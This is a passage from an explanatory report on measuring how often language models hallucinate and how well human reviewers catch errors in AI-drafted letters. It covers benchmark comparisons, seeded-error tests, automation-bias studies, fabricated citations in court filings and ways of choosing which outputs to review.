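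For code, the judge looks at the whole response and fails it if it installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. The published average combines these two units:

| | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal cases** (claims) | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| **Research questions** (claims) | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
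| **Medical guidelines** (claims) | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| **Coding** (responses) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| **Average** | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

On average, web search halved Claude's hallucination rate. The rate fell by about two-thirds on research and medical questions and by about a quarter on legal ones, but rose slightly on coding questions. GPT-5.2-thinking did no better on legal questions with search than without. Both models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

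Many of the claims counted in the 60% may be true but absent from the cited source, like the Nobel Prize in summary B, so the figure isn't the share of Claude's statements that were false. Without search, the model had to recall what a particular paper or guideline contained. On research questions, search reduced the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that the cited source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. Models now usually cite something real, so a reader who checks only that the link works will miss most of the remaining errors.

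Several choices in the design affect the rate:

- **Uncited claims.** The extractor keeps only claims that come with a reference, so a false statement without a citation does not count.
- **Reasoning effort.** On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. For Claude Opus 4.5, the setting made almost no difference.
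- **Position in the conversation.** In the three fields with citations, rates rose in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. In coding the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.
- **Rarity of the subject.** In a separate test of 350 short questions, models tended to decline questions about invented artworks and papers but to guess about real, obscure ones. A test built from invented subjects would therefore make models look more careful than they are.

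Fan and colleagues checked the judge against two postgraduates on just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. Working separately, the two postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of content. When two sets of labels differ on 12% of claims, the rates calculated from them can differ by at most 12 points, so the large gaps in the table are probably real. The gap between low and medium effort may not be real. Each model had up to 1,500 claims per field, but they came from only 100 conversations. If the correlation between claims in a conversation were 0.2, the margin of error on a 30% rate would be about 4.5 points, compared with 2.3 points for 1,500 independent claims.

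### Developers' own tests

A developer usually publishes a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and known risks. OpenAI's result of about 1% on LongFact comes from the system card for GPT-5. The developer chooses the test, the settings and the judge, and readers often cannot repeat the work.

These figures are most useful for comparing a model with its predecessor, provided the developer tested both in the same way, and least useful for comparing models from different developers. If one company reports hallucinations in 1% of claims on LongFact and another reports them in 5% of answers on a test of obscure facts, the second company's model may well be more reliable. An easy test also stops distinguishing between models. If its rate on LongFact fell from 1.0% to 0.8%, OpenAI could truthfully advertise a 20% reduction, although GPT-5 hallucinated in most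 of its cited claims on HalluHard.

### When two tests rank the same models differently

A reader might hope that different tests at least put models in the same order. For two models that appear on both AA-Omniscience and HalluHard, they do not:

| | AA-Omniscience (2025) | HalluHard, no search (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 88% | 61.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 48% | 65.6% |

Claude seems far less prone to hallucination than Gemini on AA-Omniscience, but on HalluHard Gemini has a slightly lower average rate and a lower rate in all four fields. Claude declines to answer more often, which probably explains much of the discrepancy, since the denominator used in AA-Omniscience favors models that decline. Fan and colleagues found that models decline much less often in long, open-ended answers than in short ones, so Claude's caution can help it less in long answers.

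A charity that wants a system to say "I don't know" when its policies don't cover a question should give more weight to the first column, and one that wants long letters with accurate references should give more to the second. Averaging the two columns would give 75% for Gemini and 57% for Claude, but these averages wouldn't estimate any meaningful quantity.

### What a common protocol could fix

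*Conflicting definitions.* Even a single organisation may need more than one definition of hallucination. Artificial Analysis runs a test on medical records that requires an answer to be complete and not contradict the record. Its test on legal work gives a task no credit if the result contains any material hallucination when checked against the source documents. Summary B could pass a test for contradiction but would fail HalluHard's test for support. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists both Vectara's leaderboard and AA-Omniscience under factuality, although Vectara's tests faithfulness to a document. A common protocol could standardise the terms and require every test to state which definition it uses. It should not choose one definition for all tasks, because a summary and an answer from memory can go wrong in different ways.

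*Changing judges and questions.* On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge for AA-Omniscience. It chose the new judge for its agreement with people, and reports that most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index. This is weak evidence that hallucination rates stayed stable, because hallucination has a 5% weight in the current index, so a 10-point change in the rate would move the index by only half a point.

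Version 1.1 of the test then dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. Artificial Analysis published the old and new scores side by side, which is the right remedy. A protocol could require this whenever a judge or question set changes. The test has to change over time because a fixed one eventually stops separating good models from better ones, as Vectara found. A protocol could also require judges from several developers, which Artificial Analysis already uses for some other tests to reduce bias towards a judge's own model family.

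*Leaked questions.* A test with both public and private questions can show whether models have memorised the public ones. Across 86 models, AA-Omniscience's public and private questions gave almost identical net scores, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. The models did very slightly worse on the public questions, so there was no sign of widespread leakage when version 1.1 launched in October 2026. That could change as new models train on the published half, and an average over 86 models could hide a problem with one. Keeping all questions private prevents leakage but also prevents outsiders from finding wrong reference answers. A sensible protocol would use both kinds of question and report both scores.

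OpenHalDet, a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2026, is an attempt at a common protocol for testing hallucination detectors. Using the same conditions for every detector removes many of the accidental differences between papers, such as those in questions, data splits and scoring rules. It would also expose scores inflated by faulty labels, as long as the shared labels are sound. Even under these conditions, no family of detectors performed best in every setting.

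That result is informative because the protocol had already removed the accidental differences. The remaining differences depend on the kind of errors a model makes, such as whether they vary or repeat. Prevalence is easier to deal with, because a protocol can require studies to report sensitivity and specificity, from which a buyer can calculate flag precision at the prevalence in her own organisation. She still has to estimate that prevalence, and the sensitivity may differ on her documents.

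No measurement protocol can settle disagreements that come from different tolerances for error. Two organisations may agree that a system gets 2% of deadlines wrong but disagree about whether to use it, because one sends reminders about library books and the other sends eviction notices.

### What standards bodies have published

The official standards give more guidance on organising an evaluation than on calculating a hallucination rate. NIST's 2024 framework defines confabulation and suggests ways to manage it, but sets no formula or limit. In January 2026 NIST issued a draft guide, AI 800-2, on running automated benchmarks of language models and reporting the results. It covers benchmarks in general, including how to choose a test and analyse uncertainty, where many of the problems above arise.

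ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, covers how to measure classifier performance. A hallucination detector is a classifier, so testers who have reference labels can use the specification for sensitivity, precision and ROC curves. It does not help them decide whether to label a claim "hallucinated". ISO/IEC 42001, which many companies cite in their marketing, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate under it is not evidence of a low error rate. The most closely related project is ISO/IEC 23282, on methods for evaluating the accuracy of natural language processing systems. The international committees have been developing it with their European counterparts.

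The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to declare that level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. It does not specify a metric or a minimum level. The European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards to cover the technical detail. A provider could therefore declare a hallucination rate using any of the denominators in this section, as long as it stated which one.

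### Common methods or common limits

IMDA's Starter Kit goes into more detail on method than the documents above, including a procedure for scoring an answer claim by claim. But it says that no baseline fits all applications, so each organisation has to set its own pass mark.

There is a reasonable case against letting each organisation set its own limit. A small charity may not know whether a result of 3% is good. A supplier can set its limit just above its own result. A public body buying from ten suppliers would receive ten promises it could not compare. A common limit would at least exclude the worst systems and give developers a target.

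A single limit on the hallucination rate would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. A rate of 2% might be harmless in a tool that suggests titles for internal documents but unacceptable in one that states drug doses. A model could also easily meet the limit by declining more questions, unless it had to give a minimum share of useful answers. The limit would also apply to the model's raw output, which may differ from what people receive. The charity's tenants were no better off after it switched to a model with half the hallucination rate.

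IMDA is therefore right about a universal baseline, but its argument is weaker for organisations that do the same work. Twenty housing charities that use a model to write letters about appeal deadlines face much the same harm from a wrong date. They could agree on a test set, a definition and a maximum rate of major errors, and publish results that tenants and funders could compare. The legal test at Artificial Analysis already applies a rule of this kind by giving no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, though that rule would not suit brainstorming.

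It is better to standardise the measurement method first. Common limits for particular uses can follow once several organisations have used it to measure the same thing and know what good systems achieve.

### What a published rate should disclose

A reader can interpret a rate, even one from an unfamiliar test, if its publisher provides at least the following:

1. **The definition of an error.** This includes the reference, which may be a supplied document, a cited source or the world at large, and whether a claim fails for lacking support or only for contradicting the reference.
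2. **The unit and the counts.** For answers, publish the numbers right, wrong, partial and declined. For claims, publish the total, the number wrong and any rule that excluded some, such as HalluHard's requirement of a citation.
3. **The test material.** State where the questions came from, how many there were, which version of the set the test used, which parts are public, and whether anyone chose them to be difficult.
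4. **The exact system.** Name the model version, the date, the prompt, the reasoning effort and the tools. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions varied by 20 points with reasoning effort alone.
5. **The judge.** Name its version and developer, and give its sensitivity and specificity against human labels on outputs of the same kind. If the judge has changed, give results from both versions for some of the same models.
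6. **The uncertainty.** Give a confidence interval that allows for judge errors and for claims from the same answer or conversation.
7. **Omissions and severity.** Report completeness beside the hallucination rate, and major errors separately from minor ones.
8. **Who ran the test.** Say who paid for it, who chose the questions, and whether they sell any of the systems compared.

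## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

In its earlier calculation, the charity assumed that hurried staff correct 25% of the wrong drafts they see and careful staff correct 75%. That difference alone lowered the residual error rate from 8% to 4%, so the charity needs to measure its actual catch rate. It can't get that rate from approval records, edit logs or surveys.

### Why having a reviewer proves little

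Requiring a person to approve every letter protects people only if the reviewer is good at reviewing and actually does it. *From authoring to editing* makes this point about AI-written clinical notes. The published studies it covers measure time and workload, which don't show how well reviewers check the notes or whether they check them at all.

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that an edit log with few changes could mean either good drafts or weak scrutiny. Measuring the hallucination rate separately helps distinguish the two. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recommends comparing that rate with the edit log, because a person who never overrules a system with a known error rate is not reviewing it. If 10% of drafts contain hallucinations and staff change only 3% of all drafts, they correct at most 30% of the hallucinated ones. A high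 edit rate is less informative about whether staff catch errors, because many edits only change the tone.

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed clinicians, who reported checking 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less. The 70% is self-reported and doesn't measure how many errors clinicians caught, since a person can read every line and still miss a wrong dose.

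### The seeded-error test

A direct test puts known errors into reviewers' work and counts how many they correct:

1. Specialists take ordinary drafts, check them against the policies and keep the sound ones.
2. They put one error into some of these drafts. They might change a 28-day deadline to 21 days, add a condition that the policy doesn't contain, or delete the right to appeal.
3. The software mixes the altered and unaltered drafts into the normal queue. Reviewers don't know which are which.
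4. The software records each reviewer's changes, decision and time.
5. Specialists count an error as caught only if the reviewer corrected it or rejected the draft. Someone who polishes the greeting and leaves the wrong deadline has missed the error.

Suppose the charity tests its staff on 240 drafts, 60 with a seeded error and 180 without. The staff catch 42 of the 60 errors, or 70%, with a 95% interval from about 57% to 80%. They also reject 18 of the 180 sound drafts, or 10%.

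The interval treats the 60 results as independent. If six people reviewed ten seeded drafts each, and results from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen to about 53% to 83%. Six reviewers is also a small sample, so the charity should look at each person's results before quoting an average.

Checking the sound drafts in advance is important because they may contain natural errors. At a hallucination rate of 10%, 180 unchecked drafts would contain about 18 such errors, so 18 apparent false rejections could all be correct. In a study cited by *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, AI and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error explained nearly half of their disagreements.

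False rejections need counting because a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) shows this problem in a study where the reviewers were language models. A model that reviewed its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer, but it rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not significantly improve. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from a different model family.

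Time matters because people usually use the system to save it. In simulations cited by *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors at a rural American health system and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own.

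The charity should therefore also have staff answer similar enquiries without the system, and score the system's drafts without any review. Suppose staff working alone take 12 minutes per letter and get 2% wrong, the system gets 10% wrong, and a review takes 5 minutes. At the measured rates, reviewers reject 7 wrong drafts and 9 sound ones in every 100, and rewrite all 16 correctly:

| | Wrong letters per 100 | Staff time per 100 |
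|---|---|---|
| **Staff alone** | 2 | 20 hours |
| **System alone** | 10 | None |
| **System with review** | 3 | 11.5 hours |

Review removes most of the system's errors and the charity saves over 40% of its staff time, but tenants receive more wrong letters than before the charity bought the system. A test without the first row would not have shown this increase.

### Separating skill from leniency

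A catch rate depends on how well reviewers can tell wrong drafts from sound ones and on how willing they are to reject. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each draft raises some level of suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects the draft if that level is above a personal cut-off. It also assumes that the levels for sound and wrong drafts follow bell curves of the same width, with the curve for wrong drafts centred higher.

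The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. Here z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 1.8, with an interval from about 1.4 to 2.2. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer rejects sound drafts as often as wrong ones. (Psychologists also call d′ "sensitivity", which is confusing here, because a detector's sensitivity is a percentage.)

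The position of the cut-off gives the reviewer's bias:

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-rejection rate)]

The charity's staff have a c of 0.38. A positive value means a bias towards accepting, and zero means the cut-off is midway between the two curves. The table compares these staff with two hypothetical reviewers who have the same d′. The last two columns apply their rates to 1,000 drafts, 100 of them wrong.

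| Reviewer | Catch rate | False rejections | d′ | c | Errors missed | Sound drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lenient** | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.15 | 60 | 18 |
| **Charity's staff** | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.38 | 30 | 90 |
| **Strict** | 90% | 30% | 1.8 | −0.38 | 10 | 270 |

Whether a bias towards accepting is a fault depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a needless rejection. If it does no more harm, the lenient reviewer is the best of the three, with 78 mistakes in total. If a missed error is as bad as 20 needless rejections, the strict reviewer is best. Its 10 missed errors and 270 needless rejections then give a weighted total of 470, compared with 690 for the charity's staff and 1,218 for the lenient reviewer.

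The distinction also helps in choosing a remedy. A stern memo might raise the catch rate from 70% to 90% and the false rejection rate from 10% to 30%. Reviewers would be more suspicious but no better at telling errors from correct answers. To raise d′, they need more knowledge, more time or better evidence on the screen.

d′ is unstable in small samples, and it is infinite for a reviewer who rejects no sound drafts. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total.

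### Making the seeds realistic

Crude errors inflate the catch rate because any reviewer would reject, for example, a letter that allows 500 days to appeal. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark of AI peer review, used a language model to insert contradictions into research papers. Human raters read 50 of these contradictions and marked only 8% as obviously AI-generated, but 34% as not following from the neighbouring sentences. A reviewer could notice such a break without knowing the subject.

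The best errors to plant in test drafts are the kinds the system has already made. The charity's specialists have labelled many hallucinated drafts, so they can put the same kinds of error in the same places in new drafts. They should include omissions. *For the record* notes that these may be particularly hard to identify, because the reviewer has to recognise what is missing.

Ghanem proposes checking whether the seeded errors are too easy to catch by dividing the miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on seeded ones. To calculate this ratio, specialists would read a random sample of drafts that staff have already reviewed. If staff missed 30% of the seeded errors but 45% of the system's own, the ratio would be 1.5, and the seeded test would overstate how well they catch the system's errors.

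The share of drafts that contain a seeded error also affects the measured catch rate. In the experiments described below, between 22% and 50% of the items were wrong. People who see an error every few drafts are probably more alert than people who see one every 50 drafts. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts became less vigilant when automation was reliably right and regained their vigilance when its reliability varied. A test with many errors therefore probably overstates the everyday catch rate.

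Seeding an error in one draft in 50 would be closer to normal work, but collecting 60 results would take 3,000 drafts, or ten weeks at 300 a week. If the natural error rate is also about 2%, even this low rate would double the number of errors staff meet, so the test would still change the work it measures. The charity could start with a concentrated test, which gives an answer within days, and then continue seeding at a low rate to see whether reviewers' attention fades.

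### Seeding live work

A seeded error in a live queue can reach a real person if the reviewer misses it. The software must therefore hold every seeded draft after review, whatever the reviewer decided, and someone should check each day that the number of drafts held matches the number seeded. Seeding a copy of a closed case under an invented name is safer than altering a letter that a tenant is waiting for. Eviction cases and other urgent work should stay out of live tests, and staff can review copies of them in a separate session.

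Secret tests can also damage trust. The charity should tell staff beforehand that some drafts will contain deliberate errors, what it will record and who will see the results, without saying which drafts or when. This warning may make staff more careful for a while, which is another reason to run the test for more than a week. If managers use individual scores for discipline, staff have a reason to reject anything doubtful, and the results will then reflect their fear of being caught out. The charity should also weigh the time staff spend on seeded drafts against the benefits of the test, because they could have spent that time on tenants.

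### Experiments with doctors

The study closest to the charity's situation is by Biro and colleagues (2025), summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In a simulation, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the doctors edited out the errors before "sending" the replies.

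On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the wrong drafts. For each wrong draft, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use. With only four errors, the average depends heavily on how hard those four were to catch. Calculating d′ would require both the catch rate and the share of the 14 sound drafts that the doctors needlessly corrected.

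*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial to measure automation bias when doctors take advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual references. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

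| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic reasoning score** | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| **First-choice diagnosis correct** | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Three blinded doctors scored the reasoning. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the scores average all six cases and the errors did not lower scores in the three sound cases, reasoning scores fell by about 28 points in the flawed cases, about twice the average loss across all six.

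This is strong evidence that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice, but weaker evidence of automation bias. The comparison group had correct advice to copy, and no group worked without AI. Some of the gap may therefore come from correct advice helping the comparison group, rather than from errors misleading the other group. A third group without AI would have separated these two effects.

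An older kind of AI gives a clearer picture of the harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly:

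| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were right only 45.5% of the time after a wrong suggestion. They would be unlikely to have scored that low on ordinary mammograms without help, so the wrong suggestions probably caused much of the drop in accuracy.

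Some evidence is more encouraging. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, while a language model's errors tend to read smoothly, which may explain some of the difference from Biro and colleagues' result. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent text makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it found tested this directly.

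### When people research a wrong answer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether more time and a search engine help people judge answers outside their own expertise. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

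In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer.

In the published figures, each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer, a catch rate of 38%. (In 20 of those 72 cases, the model itself switched to the right answer during the conversation.) But participants also ended up wrong on about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly, more than the 72 that were corrected. The false-rejection rate was about 18%, and d′ was only 0.6.

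An average would hide these opposite changes. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes for the worse as well as for the better.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, then researched online for about 20 minutes without using chatbots. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Another ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers scored 73%.

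Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A participant who confirms one claim in the answer may trust the rest. Paying the later recruits a $15 bonus per correct answer did not prevent this.

The participants were not experts, and a housing officer knows far more about appeal deadlines than most people know about Lojban, so the results apply best to a reviewer checking something she could not have written herself.

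These results also fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. According to Recchia and colleagues, the losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, but better than the people alone when they were. Taken alone, the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

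Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that also found no advantage for doctors using AI over whichever performed better alone, the doctor or the AI. It gives distrust as one explanation, because people often overrule advice even after learning that it is more accurate than their own judgment. Automation bias lowers the catch rate and distrust raises false rejections, so a test with seeded errors needs to measure both.

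### Fabricated citations in court

Hallucinated material still reaches courts, even though lawyers should be good reviewers. The American Bar Association tells them to verify all AI output, and anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, typically a fake citation, along with some in which AI use remained unconfirmed.

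The database held about 712 decisions in December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin later put the total at 1,352, and the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gave 1,545 on 4 June 2026. Pfefferkorn observes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

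The cases show that review sometimes fails even when the check is simple and the reviewer risks a public reprimand. They can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because nobody knows how many fake citations lawyers removed before filing. The database would look the same whether lawyers removed 1,500 fakes and let 1,500 through, a catch rate of 50%, or removed 148,500 and let 1,500 through, a catch rate of 99%. It also omits fakes that neither the judge nor the other side noticed, and its growth may reflect wider use of AI or more vigilant judges as much as careless lawyers.

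Many of the cases had no professional reviewer. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites a tracker that had recorded 1,345 incidents as of April 2026. Of these, 803 involved people representing themselves, 509 involved attorneys and 16 involved judges.

Real filings can still improve a seeded test. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) classified the citation errors in court filings and inserted similar ones into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. They tested AI checkers, not lawyers. In the best result they highlight, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors with an F1 of 55.0%, which implies that only about 41% of its flags were right. Giving lawyers the same excerpts, mixed with sound ones, would measure the share of errors they catch, which the court cases can't.

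### Which remedies work

Asking reviewers to form a judgement before they see the output should stop the output from influencing it. Ghanem cites a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced over-reliance on AI. However, Recchia and colleagues' participants also gave an initial answer before they saw the model's, and they still moved towards the model's answer when it was wrong. Their unaided accuracy was 55% in the first experiment, so they had little reason to defend their initial answers. The method is more promising for people who know the subject. The charity's staff could look up the deadline, the amount and the eligibility conditions, enter them in a form, and only then open the draft. This takes time, but much less than writing the whole letter.

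Links to sources make checking faster, though none of these experiments tested links by themselves. Recchia and colleagues' second experiment is a reason not to rely on access to sources alone, because its participants could use the whole web and had 20 minutes per question. Links also can't correct a retrieval failure. If a link leads to the old policy, even a conscientious reviewer who follows it will confirm the wrong deadline. Links should open the relevant passage and show its date, and the test should include some seeded errors from outdated documents.

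Highlighting doubtful output has the best direct evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a confidence score with a green, amber or red light, based on ratings by three other language models. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

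The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the lights made the difference. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because different models sometimes make the same mistakes.

Highlighting can also draw reviewers' attention away from the text that isn't highlighted. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert programmers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. They found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. Suppose the charity's detector highlights 40 of the 60 seeded errors. Without highlighting, staff catch 28 of those 40 and 14 of the other 20. With highlighting, they catch 36 of the 40 but only 6 of the 20. The total is 42 both times, but with highlighting staff miss 14 of the 20 errors that the detector missed. The charity should report separate catch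 rates for highlighted and unhighlighted errors.

Training and warnings have the weakest support. Every doctor in the 2025 trial had received 20 hours of training, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so training may have helped without solving the problem. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a manipulated version of ChatGPT recommended an insecure method to 76 people working on software. Warnings did not overcome their reliance on it.

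Showing people errors they have missed may work better than general advice. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 law students, those who had encountered fabricated citations said they checked more often. The clinicians in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* who had seen more errors also reported checking more thoroughly. Both surveys show only correlations in self-reported data, but the charity can easily test this with seeded errors. After a batch, it can show each reviewer the errors she missed and see whether her d′ rises in the next batch.

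Comparing remedies takes more seeded errors than measuring one catch rate. With 60 seeded errors in each of two randomly chosen groups, the charity would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 70% to 90%. To have the same chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80%, it would need about 290 per group, and more if each person reviews many of them.

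## Deciding which outputs a person reviews

The seeded-error test measures what share of errors the housing charity's staff catch in the drafts they read. The charity still has to decide which drafts staff should read. They could read every draft, a random sample, only those the detector flags, or the kinds of letter in which a mistake would do the most harm.

### Everything, a sample, the flagged drafts or the dangerous ones

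This example uses the 10,000 drafts from the detector test, 200 of which are hallucinated. The detector flags 1,140 drafts, including 160 of the hallucinated ones. We assume staff catch 70% of the errors in the drafts they review, each review takes five minutes, and 1,000 of the drafts are eviction letters with the same error rate as the rest.

| Drafts reviewed | Number | Staff time | Errors left |
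|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 0 hours | 200 (2.00%) |
| **Random sample** | 1,140 | 95 hours | 184 (1.84%) |
| **Eviction letters** | 1,000 | 83 hours | 186 (1.86%) |
| **Flagged drafts** | 1,140 | 95 hours | 88 (0.88%) |
| **Flagged drafts and eviction letters** | 2,026 | 169 hours | 85 (0.85%) |
| **Everything** | 10,000 | 833 hours | 60 (0.60%) |

For the same 95 hours, reviewing the flagged drafts removes 112 errors and reviewing a random sample removes 16.

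The last row, for full review, assumes that staff stay as alert over 10,000 drafts as over 1,140. Full review leaves fewer errors than selective review only if its catch rate exceeds the detector's sensitivity multiplied by the catch rate on flagged drafts, which is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Staff must also read nearly nine times as many drafts, and 49 of every 50 are sound. If their attention slips and the catch rate falls to 50%, full review leaves 100 errors, more than selective review does. Full review also leads to more needless rewriting, since staff who reject 10% of sound drafts would reject 980 of them, compared with 98 if they read only flagged drafts.

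Selective review can also weaken staff's attention, because six in seven flags are false alarms and staff may start to dismiss them. If that cuts the catch rate to 45%, they correct 72 errors and leave 128 (1.28%). The false-alarm rate can therefore raise the residual error rate by lowering the catch rate, even though it isn't in the formula for the residual. The charity should run its seeded test on a queue with the same mix of real errors and false alarms that staff will see.

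Adding all the eviction letters to the flagged drafts requires 886 more readings and catches only about three more errors, all in eviction letters. The number of errors left in those letters falls from about nine to six. Preventing each wrong eviction letter takes roughly 26 hours of reading, which is reasonable if the letter could make someone lose their home.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a single ranking that takes severity into account:

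review value = risk of error × ease of correction × severity / cost of review

The test covered 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value selected almost the same number of wrong answers for review. But the evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the wrong answers chosen by review value, compared with 43 of those chosen by risk.

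The method put wrong numbers at the top of the queue because they are easy to correct, and it left every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence unreviewed. When errors were weighted by severity, more error remained than under the risk ranking. Park and colleagues gave no credit for rejecting an answer that the reviewer could not repair, and no people took part in the study. A housing officer can reject a misleading letter and write a new one, so the charity should rank outputs by risk and severity and leave out ease of correction.

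Adding some ordinary review to selective review makes the result depend less on the detector. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for American food benefits. When the software flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met their error target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it when ordinary review was added. When the software flagged all of those errors, the counts were 21 and 27.

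### Risk-coverage curves

Coverage is the share of outputs that an organisation releases without review, and risk is the error rate among those outputs. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes. If the detector's scores are informative, risk falls as coverage falls, because the most doubtful outputs go to people first.

These are four points on the curve for the charity's detector:

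| Drafts reviewed | Coverage | Errors in unread drafts | Risk | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200 | 2.00% | 200 |
| 570 | 94% | 120 | 1.27% | 144 |
| 1,140 | 89% | 40 | 0.45% | 88 |
| 3,109 | 69% | 31 | 0.45% | 82 |

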